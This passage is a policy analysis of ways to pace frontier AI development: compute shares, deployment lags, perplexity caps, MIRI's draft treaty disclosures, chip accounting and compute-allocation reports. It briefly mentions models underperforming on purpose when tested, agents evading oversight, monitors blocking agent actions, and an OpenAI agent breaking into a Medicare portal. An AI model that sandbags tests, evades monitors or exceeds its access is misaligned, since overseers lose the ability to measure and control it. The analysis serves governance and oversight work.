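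The company is still buying and renting chips, however. If its total compute grows g-fold each year, then after t years it is back at its old level of research when

0.20 × gᵗ = 0.66, so t = ln(3.3) / ln(g)

With g = 4, t is 0.86 years, or about ten months. After that, the company does more research than it did before the cap, even though every disclosure reports the permitted 20 percent. If total compute keeps growing at the same rate, the cap sets research compute back by about ten months but does not slow its growth after that. Keeping research compute at its reduced level would require lowering the permitted share to 5 percent after one year and 1.25 percent after two.

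The fourfold growth is the yearly increase in Anthropic's spending on compute, as reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, which would lengthen the ten months to 13.

These figures measure spending in dollars, which is an imperfect guide to computing power. Capacity grows faster than spending when chips do more work per dollar, and more slowly when a shortage drives up rental prices. As a physical measure, Epoch AI used the power of OpenAI's data centres, which roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025 and reached 1.9 gigawatts. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, the growth rate will have slowed to 2.5-fold a year, and research would take about 16 months to recover. Power is also an imperfect measure because newer chips do more work per watt.

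The blog version of Larsen and Dean's (2026) proposal estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The formula above gives 13 months for that cap at fourfold growth, so their estimate looks reasonable if research compute matters most. They do not think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

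Capping research as a share of total compute also lets a company raise its research limit by increasing the total. Under a 20 percent cap, every four extra hours of other work permit one more hour of research, so a company could raise its limit by giving its models away or running pointless jobs on old chips. A company with ten times as much compute as its rival would be allowed to do ten times as much research.

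The total is easier to establish for some companies than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, so bills from the companies that rent it to them could serve as an independent record. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips, most of which are used for other things. If all of Google's chips counted towards the total, a 20 percent limit might allow DeepMind to continue unchanged.

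An absolute cap on H100-equivalent hours a year would avoid most of these problems. The cap would limit research however fast the company grew, and neither free samples nor pointless jobs would raise the allowance. However, converting other chips into the number of H100s with the same total performance requires a conversion rate, which depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in one year the capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations but 4.6-fold for running AI agents. A company with many new chips would therefore appear to have far less computing capacity if the rate were based on 8-bit operations than if it were based on running AI agents.

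Companies would find an absolute cap less appealing, because it would restrict them more each year. The cap would also have to fall over time to keep AI progress at a steady speed, since better algorithms get more out of each chip.

### A waiting period before a model joins the research

A deployment lag is counted in days, the simplest unit. It also has an advantage over a limit on the share of compute, because it slows development proportionally more as research speeds up. If a company needs four months to build a model with the help of the previous one, a three-month wait lengthens the cycle to seven months. If AI later cuts the building time to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because staff and older models keep working during the wait.

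The difficulty is deciding when a model is new. Developers retrain and adjust their models all the time, and a company could present a much stronger model as an update to one whose lag has already passed. A regulator could cap the further training, in FLOP, allowed for an update, but the lag would then depend on the FLOP accounting that it seemed to make unnecessary.

Outsiders also cannot see whether staff are using the new model early. Larsen and Dean seem right to argue that a company could obey almost any restriction on most of its chips and ignore it on a few that it hides or misreports, so even rules that do not mention compute need an account of how the company used its compute.

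### Measured capability

Test results come closest to measuring what people fear. They would also account for better algorithms automatically, which a count of FLOP does not. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not mature enough to decide when restrictions should apply. Models soon become too capable for existing tests, and a high score may not show that a model is dangerous, even if a low score shows that it is harmless.

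A cap also gives developers a reason to want low test scores, whereas competition for customers makes them want high ones. Low scores are easier to fake, because a developer can make a model fail on purpose but will struggle to make it show knowledge it does not have. A model might even underperform by itself if it recognises that it is being tested. Testing also requires an existing model, and by then the developer may have already exceeded the cap.

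### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which avoids some of these problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A tester runs the model on a passage that was not in its training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each successive piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

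OpenAI runs this test on its own private code. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right piece (e to the power of minus the loss) rose from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where this probability would be about 50 percent.

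*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity as a common measure. They would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki has not said what the first limit should be or when it should start.

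Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP. A developer that learns to train the same model with half the operations can then train a stronger one within a FLOP limit, but not within a perplexity limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, making much the same point. A developer can also follow the loss during a run and stop before it reaches the limit.

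### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve and a response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks may be more dangerous.

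Anthropic supports the first of these objections with figures reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 12 points lower on the index. Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

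In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. For 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he related scores on Epoch AI's capability index to the base model's perplexity and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models as a group. He concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range from 35 to 75 percent of the present speed. He cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models. The slowdown might also be smaller because the developers he studied faced no cap, and under one they would surely have put more effort into the later stages.

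Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Each company tests on its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Companies also cut text into pieces differently, which changes the reported loss even when two models predict a passage equally well. If the values of −ln p for the passage add up to 1,000 for both models, a company that cuts it into 1,000 pieces reports a loss of 1.0, and one that cuts it into 1,300 reports 0.77. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

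Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Using one shared passage would give every developer the same test, but someone other than the developers would have to keep the passage secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well.

Under a cap, though, the bigger worry is that a developer will make its model look less capable than it is. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, yet it can be as capable as any other model. He suspects that companies could find less absurd versions of the same trick. Anyone trying to catch them would need access to the model and its training code, as well as the reported score.

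The two companies are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits on "perplexity and other measurements", and Anthropic wants to combine overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had also offered compute allocation as a public measure. The Rupture Brief points to a difference that may matter more: Anthropic's reply brings in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's essays do not.

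### Using several units together

| | Can outsiders measure it? | Link to risk | Easy ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FLOP per run** | Fairly well, if they can check utilisation | Weakens as methods improve | Split the run, or leave work out |
| **Share of compute for research** | Only with records of what the chips did | Covers experiments, but research can still grow | Relabel research, or enlarge the total |
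| **Deployment lag** | Dates are easy, early internal use is not | Mainly self-improvement | Call a new model an update |
| **Measured capability** | Only once a model exists | Closest | Fail on purpose |
| **Perplexity** | During training, with a common test | Good for pretraining, misses later stages | Move effort to later stages, or inflate the score |

Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute partly because each guards against error or fraud in the other. The same reasoning applies to the units in the table. If a developer gets around a perplexity cap by doing more reinforcement learning, the chip-hours this takes should appear in its reported research compute. A developer that relabels research as customer service may report a flat research budget while its loss keeps falling, which would give an auditor reason to investigate.

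An absolute cap on research compute, with perplexity and test results as cross-checks, therefore seems more promising than any single number. FLOP per run would still be useful for deciding which developers the rules cover, since a regulator can estimate it from outside before it has access to anything else. But the cap and cross-checks would require developers to hand over much more than a FLOP total, including records of individual jobs, the loss during training and access to unreleased models.

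## What governments, chip makers and developers would disclose

A limit on AI development needs declarations from several kinds of party because no single party has all the relevant information. A developer can report on its own training runs but does not know how many AI chips are in its country, and a chip maker knows how many chips it has sold but not what its customers do with them. Inspectors learn most when they can compare one party's figures with another's.

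The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for a moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China, with a technical body that receives the declarations. Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement. But their draft includes numbers and deadlines, which most proposals for pacing lack, and many of its reporting duties would also suit a milder limit.

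### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A party that plans a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP has to report it in advance and wait for permission. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The limit is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that existed when the agreement began. Many developers of these models have published the parameters, which nobody can now withdraw.

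The ban would cover every large model of recent years. Training the example model with 400 billion parameters took 36 times the permitted 10²⁴ FLOP, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods will get more out of the same compute by the time an agreement starts. Operations on 8-bit numbers count in full, so developers cannot lower their total by switching to a less precise format.

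The duty to declare chips begins at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger group of chips, whether in one place or joined by fast links, has to be in a facility that the government has declared. This threshold fits the limits on training. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s deliver

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

and reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but 10²⁴ only after two years. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade the reporting duty within about a week, but would need two years to break the ban.

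Better algorithms would weaken the chip threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the threshold would have to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. No government could keep a register of every chip, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and research would be much harder to monitor than a stock of chips.

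### What governments would declare

| Item | Content | When | Breach it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Register of chip clusters and data centres** | Location, type and number of chips, serial numbers, links between chips | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 | A hidden or enlarged data centre |
| **Transfers and exports** | Chips, sender, receiver and route | 14 days before each move | Diversion to an undeclared site or a non-member |
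| **State and military AI projects** | The same details as for private sites and runs | With the register, and before each run | A government that exempts itself |
| **Enforcement** | Inspections, inquiries, violations, penalties | Every quarter, and at once for an illegal run | A government that does not look for violations |

The first register would be the hardest to compile, because governments would have to find chips bought before reporting was required. They could use sales records, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. The register would also list the links between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links than running models for customers does, so a site with training-grade links that supposedly does no training would warrant a visit.

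A register updated every 90 days can fall well behind. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth had gone on for long and nobody had retired any chips, each quarter would add about 26 percent to the existing stock, and a 90-day-old register would miss about a fifth of the world's capacity. The draft fills much of this gap by requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body must approve each transfer, and would normally allow sales to other members and refuse sales to countries outside the agreement.

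Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate those with around 10,000 without a declaration. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Declarations would therefore add the most information about smaller sites, where a false declaration is also hardest to detect. They also mention an alternative timetable that would start with the largest sites, with a deadline of 10 days for those above 100,000 and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would keep the early workload within what inspectors can handle, but it would give a government more time to hide its smaller sites.

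Military and intelligence sites are harder to deal with. The limits on training bind governments as well as companies, so a defence ministry would have to report a large training run beforehand. But an intelligence agency may own far more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI, and it will not want foreign inspectors inside. The draft would allow more automatic checks and less physical access at such sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members may consider this unfair, but leaving the sites out entirely would be worse, because a government is better placed than any company to hide a large project.

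A government that discovers a run above the limit must also report it and stop it. This duty could make a diligent government look worse than one that never inspects and so has no violations to report. Regular enforcement reports should therefore include the numbers of both inspections and violations. If a country with hundreds of data centres reported no violations and no inspections, its report of zero violations would be no more trustworthy than the zero in the CFC-11 figures.

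### What chip makers and cloud companies would declare

| Item | Content | When | Breach it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Production** | Chips made, by type and serial number, and the memory and processors used | Monthly | Chips that left the factory unrecorded |
| **Sales and deliveries** | Buyer, number, serial numbers, site of installation | At each delivery | Smuggling, or an undeclared cluster |
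| **Cloud rentals** | Customer, chips, hours and site | Every two weeks | Compute that a developer left out of its own report |
| **Disposal** | Serial numbers, method, witness | At each destruction | Working chips written off as scrap |

Few companies would have to report production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Under the draft, monitoring would cover each chip from the factories that make its memory and processor, through testing and assembly, to its installation in a declared cluster. A factory that could not be monitored this way would have to stop making AI chips.

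TSMC's reports pose a diplomatic problem, because China does not accept Taiwan as a state that could join a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. China is building its own chip industry, and its factories would also have to report.

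With these reports, inspectors could balance the books for each country, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium:

chips declared = previous stock + made + imported − exported − destroyed − sold to small owners

The last term is necessary because groups of 16 chips or fewer stay off the register. An invented country might have these figures for one 90-day period:

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
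| Stock in the previous register | 2,000,000 |
| Made | + 300,000 |
| Imported | + 100,000 |
| Exported | − 150,000 |
| Destroyed, with certificates | − 40,000 |
| Sold to small owners | − 10,000 |
| **Expected stock** | **2,200,000** |
| **Stock in the new register** | **2,178,000** |
| **Missing** | **22,000** |

The missing 1 percent of chips amounts to 22,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, they would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 32 hours, and by the next register they could complete almost seventy times that much computation. A moratorium would therefore need far more accurate records than warehouse accounting usually requires.

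The government might say that the missing chips were on their way to customers. If deliveries take two weeks, about 47,000 of the 300,000 new chips would be in transit at any time, so the explanation would be plausible. Inspectors could test it only if the books listed each shipment. The government might also say that the chips had broken down, but the draft counts a broken chip as working until an inspector has watched its destruction and the technical body has a certificate. Without this rule, an owner could report thousands of working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

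Sales to small owners are probably the weakest entry, because a dealer could report 10,000 single sales to invented buyers and gather the chips in one warehouse. Under the draft, governments need only make reasonable efforts to monitor such sales. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once governments have listed the larger clusters, which seems optimistic for countries where someone is trying to collect them.

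Export and import reports should also match. To avoid the mismatches common under the Arms Trade Treaty, both sides should report the same event, preferably delivery, and list the chips' serial numbers. Inspectors could then track individual chips and notice if someone had replaced a new model with an old one.

The balance would not reveal a secret factory, because it would include only chips declared when they leave a factory. Reports from memory makers could help detect one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so the 300,000 new chips in the example would need 24 million gigabytes. If memory makers had delivered 26 million, the surplus would be enough for another 25,000 chips. Factories waste some memory and keep some in stock, so a small surplus would not prove that chips had gone undeclared, but one that grew every quarter would be suspicious.

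Cloud companies can show who is using the chips. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that they issue usage reports in a standard format, mainly to help customers who rent from several of them track their usage. A regulator could use the same reports to check a developer's figures. If cloud companies billed a developer for 40 million H100-hours over two weeks but the developer reported only 36 million, the missing 4 million hours would amount to about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. This check would work well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all of their hardware, but much less well for Google, which would be reporting on itself as both cloud company and customer.

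### What developers would declare

| Item | Content | When | Breach it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planned training runs** | Expected FLOP, site, chips, dates; under a moratorium also code and data | Before each run | A run above the cap, or one that nobody declared |
| **Training compute of each model** | Total FLOP and how the developer counted it | When training ends | A run that grew beyond its plan |
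| **Compute allocation** | Shares for research, customers, safety and idle chips, and the total | Every two weeks | Too much capabilities research |
| **AI's share of research** | How much of the work AI does, and which internal models do it | Every quarter | Use of a new model before its waiting period ends |
| **Incidents** | What happened, when, and who was affected | Within days | Failed safeguards, stolen models |

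The report a developer files before a training run is the only disclosure made before the model exists. MIRI's draft would require all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then check that the run uses only methods on an approved list, and both must approve it in writing. Companies would be very reluctant to show their code to a rival government. If an agreement capped training but still allowed large runs, the expected FLOP, the site, the number of chips and the dates could be enough. If a developer announced a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but reserved 10,000 H100s for 100 days, a regulator could ask why, since those chips can do 3.5 times as much in that time.

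Developers know how much compute they used to train their finished models, but they rarely publish it. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) summarises the case for publishing it that the statistics website Our World in Data made in December. Outside researchers cannot even roughly estimate the training compute of half of the models in the website's database, and most of those models are at the frontier. Their estimates for the rest can be wrong by a factor of up to 30. An estimate for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore be as low as 3 × 10²³, well within MIRI's limit, or as high as 3 × 10²⁶.

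Our World in Data wants the figures because they would show what is driving AI progress. If most of it comes from larger training runs, the time needed to build data centres and power stations will limit its speed. If it comes mainly from better methods, progress could be much faster. Ritchie points out that companies could publish the numbers the same day, since they already have to calculate them for regulators.

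AI developers have become less open, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to the inclusion of companies not previously scored, such as DeepSeek and xAI.

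A developer that published a total would still need to explain how it had counted. The total would also leave out experiments that never led to a model, so enforcing a cap on research would require the company to report everything its chips did.

### Reporting how a company uses its compute

Dean and Larsen designed such a report for the AI Futures Project, a research group. They call it a verified compute allocation disclosure, and it would take four steps.

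**Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours and the person or account responsible. For research, the log also points to the code and data, to any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and to the agent that started it. An auditor could then trace the work even if one agent launched fifty others. For customer work, the company records the model, the amount of text, and whether it later used the conversation for training. It also keeps the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids it. A company could exploit this exception by disguising research as work for such a customer.

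**Classification.** Software and staff decide which jobs count as capabilities research, and the company converts all chip-hours into a common unit. It also has to estimate how much of its hardware was idle because it was broken, spare or too new to be in use. A company might be tempted to hide work in this idle share, since running secret research on its idle 7 percent would increase its capabilities research by more than a third under the proposed limits.

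**Publication.** The company publishes the result every two weeks, so a run of 100 days would overlap with at least seven reports. Each report gives the shares, the method behind them, the conversion rates between chips, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research. The company would draw them at random, giving more weight to projects that used more compute.

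If a fifth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, the chance that none of the 30 projects would be a mislabelled one is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Spotting it is another matter, because the company writes the descriptions. If readers recognised only one mislabelled project in ten, the chance of exposing the company in a given report would be

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.1)³⁰ ≈ 0.45

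which is still fairly high for a check that costs so little.

**Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they believe extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

Their example shows the same company before pacing and under it:

| Share of compute (percent) | Before | Under pacing |
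|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Customer work that the company later trains on | 2 | 1 |
| Other customer work | 19 | 51 |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

Customer work that the company trains on has its own row because the columns would not otherwise total 100 percent. A caption in the blog version describes this 2 percent as part of the 19 percent for customers, but the first column would then total only 98. Under pacing, Dean and Larsen give 19 percent for capabilities research and 20 percent for all capabilities work, which leaves 1 percent for this customer work and brings that column to 100 as well. A regulator would have to settle how to count this work, because even one percentage point is a twentieth of the allowance under a 20 percent cap.

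A published report should also give the total number of H100-equivalent hours, since a constant share can hide growing research.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also considers such records necessary for nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips. For example, an auditor enforcing a deployment lag has to rule out that the company is using a rival's model for its research instead. The rival's log would show that use as ordinary customer work. Lifland considers publishing the verified records desirable but not essential, since a regulator could enforce a cap without publication. Publication would matter more under a voluntary agreement, where rivals and the public have to judge compliance.

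Lifland also makes a good case against relying only on reports of large training runs. If companies must wait for permission to train but can continue their experiments, they will accumulate better methods they have not yet used. Progress could then come in a burst when a regulator approves the next run, and other countries could steal the methods in the meantime. A compute allocation report would show that the experiments were continuing.

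### What Anthropic has already published

Anthropic published figures of this kind about itself in September 2026. It called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Dean and Larsen's example company devotes a similar share of its research to work that does not improve capabilities before pacing, at 4 of 68 percentage points. Under pacing, that share would rise to 11 of 30 points, or 37 percent.

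Press accounts disagree about another of Anthropic's figures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of all research compute that week, while 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* reports that safety work took 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research. The first version seems more likely, because one of the limits Anthropic discussed would cap the share of compute available to AI research agents, and this figure would measure that share. To prevent such confusion, a disclosure form should say next to every percentage what it is a percentage of.

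Anthropic also chose the single week that the snapshot covers, and published it almost two months later. A company could pick a week between two large runs, or start a compute-heavy safety project just before the count. Reporting every two weeks on fixed dates would prevent companies from choosing the week. Even an accurate share is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes safety, since safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic made this point itself, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

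### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research its AI, Claude, carries out. It collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company performs each kind of task, and a separate copy rated AI's role on Epoch AI's six-step scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning that a person gives general instructions and supervises while AI does most of the work.

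By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and worked fully by itself on none of it. The rise is too large for rating errors to plausibly explain all of it. But the index has an obvious weakness as a basis for a legal limit, because Claude rates its own contribution. If Anthropic switched to a newer Claude for the rating, the index might change even if the work did not. An outside assessor could rate a sample of the same tasks and publish how often its ratings matched Claude's.

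*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes giving the US government information of this kind through regular, confidential reports on how far developers have automated their research. Only a handful of wealthy frontier developers would have to report, and the whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The government would also learn about frontier models that a company uses internally but has not released. This may be the most useful part for a deployment lag, which applies to those models. A regulator could compare the date a model finished training with the date staff or AI agents first used it for research.

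A report on automation is easier to interpret alongside a figure for research compute. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe how METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed some 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's part below half once the growth in research compute is taken into account. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which

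speed of software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

where labour includes the work of AI. In this model, twice as much research compute raises the speed by a factor of 2⁰·⁴⁵, or 1.37. Four times as much raises it by 1.87, which would account for most of the doubling. The exponents are uncertain, but a regulator choosing between a cap on research compute and a limit on AI researchers would need to know which of the two had contributed more. METR did have access to Anthropic's data, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, so readers cannot settle the matter for themselves.

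### Incidents, and who hears about them

Incident reports cover events that a developer did not plan, such as an AI agent breaking into a website. They contain little information about how much research a company is doing, but they can show that a safeguard an agreement depends on has failed. According to PYMNTS, a bill in the US Congress would require companies to report AI models that try to evade human oversight or get around their safeguards. Companies would also have to report unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and incidents involving chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats. Theft of the parameters matters particularly under a moratorium, because the thief would have a finished model without doing a training run that others could detect.

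The reporting duty needs a clear threshold, because automatic monitors often block agents' actions. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and found that its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month at one company. Another system, which reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and Anthropic's staff look at about 50 of them. No regulator could read reports on all of these. But if a company reports only the most serious cases, it decides which ones qualify, so it should also publish the totals and its rule for choosing.

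Without a firm deadline for disclosure, a government may not learn of an incident for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* in the Australian technology magazine Information Age (2026).

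Even a quarterly report, filed in July, would have reached the Australian government sooner if it had been sent there. But a company could have filed it in the United States without anyone in Australia seeing it. The reporting duty therefore has to specify when the deadline starts and who receives the report, including the developer's own regulator, the owner of the affected system and that owner's government. If the deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident, a company that monitors its agents carelessly gets more time, so the report should give the dates of both the incident and its discovery.

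## Deciding what is public and what stays confidential

A company can send an incident report to several governments with little risk, but if it sent them its training code, rivals might learn how to build the same model. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify who receives each item. Sixteen AI companies agreed on a general test at a 2024 summit in Seoul, promising to report publicly on how they manage risk except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would share the rest with trusted recipients such as their home governments.

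In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) applied this test to what a company could report before a large training run. A rival that knows when the run will end can guess the release date and hurry its own product to market, and the expected FLOP reveals much of the run's cost. But the same dates would let outside testers reserve staff and give schools and job centres time to prepare. Legislators have to decide how to weigh these harms and benefits, which Belfield mostly leaves to others.

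He also points out that a reader can check the length of a training run, its FLOP, the amount of data and the expected capability against one another. At least one recipient needs all four, because nobody could make this comparison if the public received only the FLOP, a regulator only the dates and an auditor only the data.

### What publication can give away

Research methods are probably a developer's most valuable secrets, and publishing them would also weaken a cap on compute. If a company published a way to train the same model with 30 percent fewer operations, every developer under the cap could do work that previously required about 1.43 times the permitted compute (1 / 0.7). A regulator would have to lower the cap by 30 percent to keep progress at its old speed.

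Publishing a data centre's location may help an attacker, but Belfield doubts that secrecy about the largest sites achieves much, because satellite images show their gas turbines and links to power plants. Details of locks, staff vetting and network defences are more sensitive. He suggests that a company publicly state whether its security is sufficient, and tell only its government which level it meets on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The public statement would contain little information, but the company would have to answer for it after a theft.

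The trade-off between transparency and security is most severe at military sites, since a full register would show an adversary how much computing power the armed forces have and where to strike it. National totals for civilian chips would reveal much less.

Companies can easily claim that disclosure would harm them commercially, and outsiders have difficulty testing that claim. Some of this harm is real, and it can affect third parties. For example, a cloud company's usage reports would expose the plans of customers who do not develop AI. But companies also describe their training data as commercially sensitive, and Belfield notes the allegation that disclosing it would reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. A regulator should therefore ask for a specific reason for each item a company wants to withhold.

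### Opening all research to everyone

Some researchers would accept nearly all of these drawbacks. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, recommends what it calls Plan A and presents a scenario of how it might go. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

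The plan depends on "total research transparency", which Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Under this proposal, everyone can see anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or model designs, and can run any experiment a researcher can run. The models' parameters stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customers' data stays private. When one country dislikes something another is doing, the two discuss it and may agree to ban it.

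Ajeya Cotra of METR knew the alternative well because she had just helped run an investigation of several AI companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to the risk that AI escapes human control, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see all of them. Once the companies had finished their redactions, METR could consult more people, who raised many considerations that the small group had missed.

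Under total transparency, outsiders would not need to know beforehand which facts matter. Cotra thinks checking compliance would become almost trivial, because anyone could look, and rules would need less precise wording. Researchers at competing companies would make especially good critics, since they have the expertise and a motive to find faults. A company would also find it much harder to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that a government uses.

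She nevertheless calls the idea "a very tall order", because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. She warns that this system would leave people less able to judge whether they can trust powerful AI.

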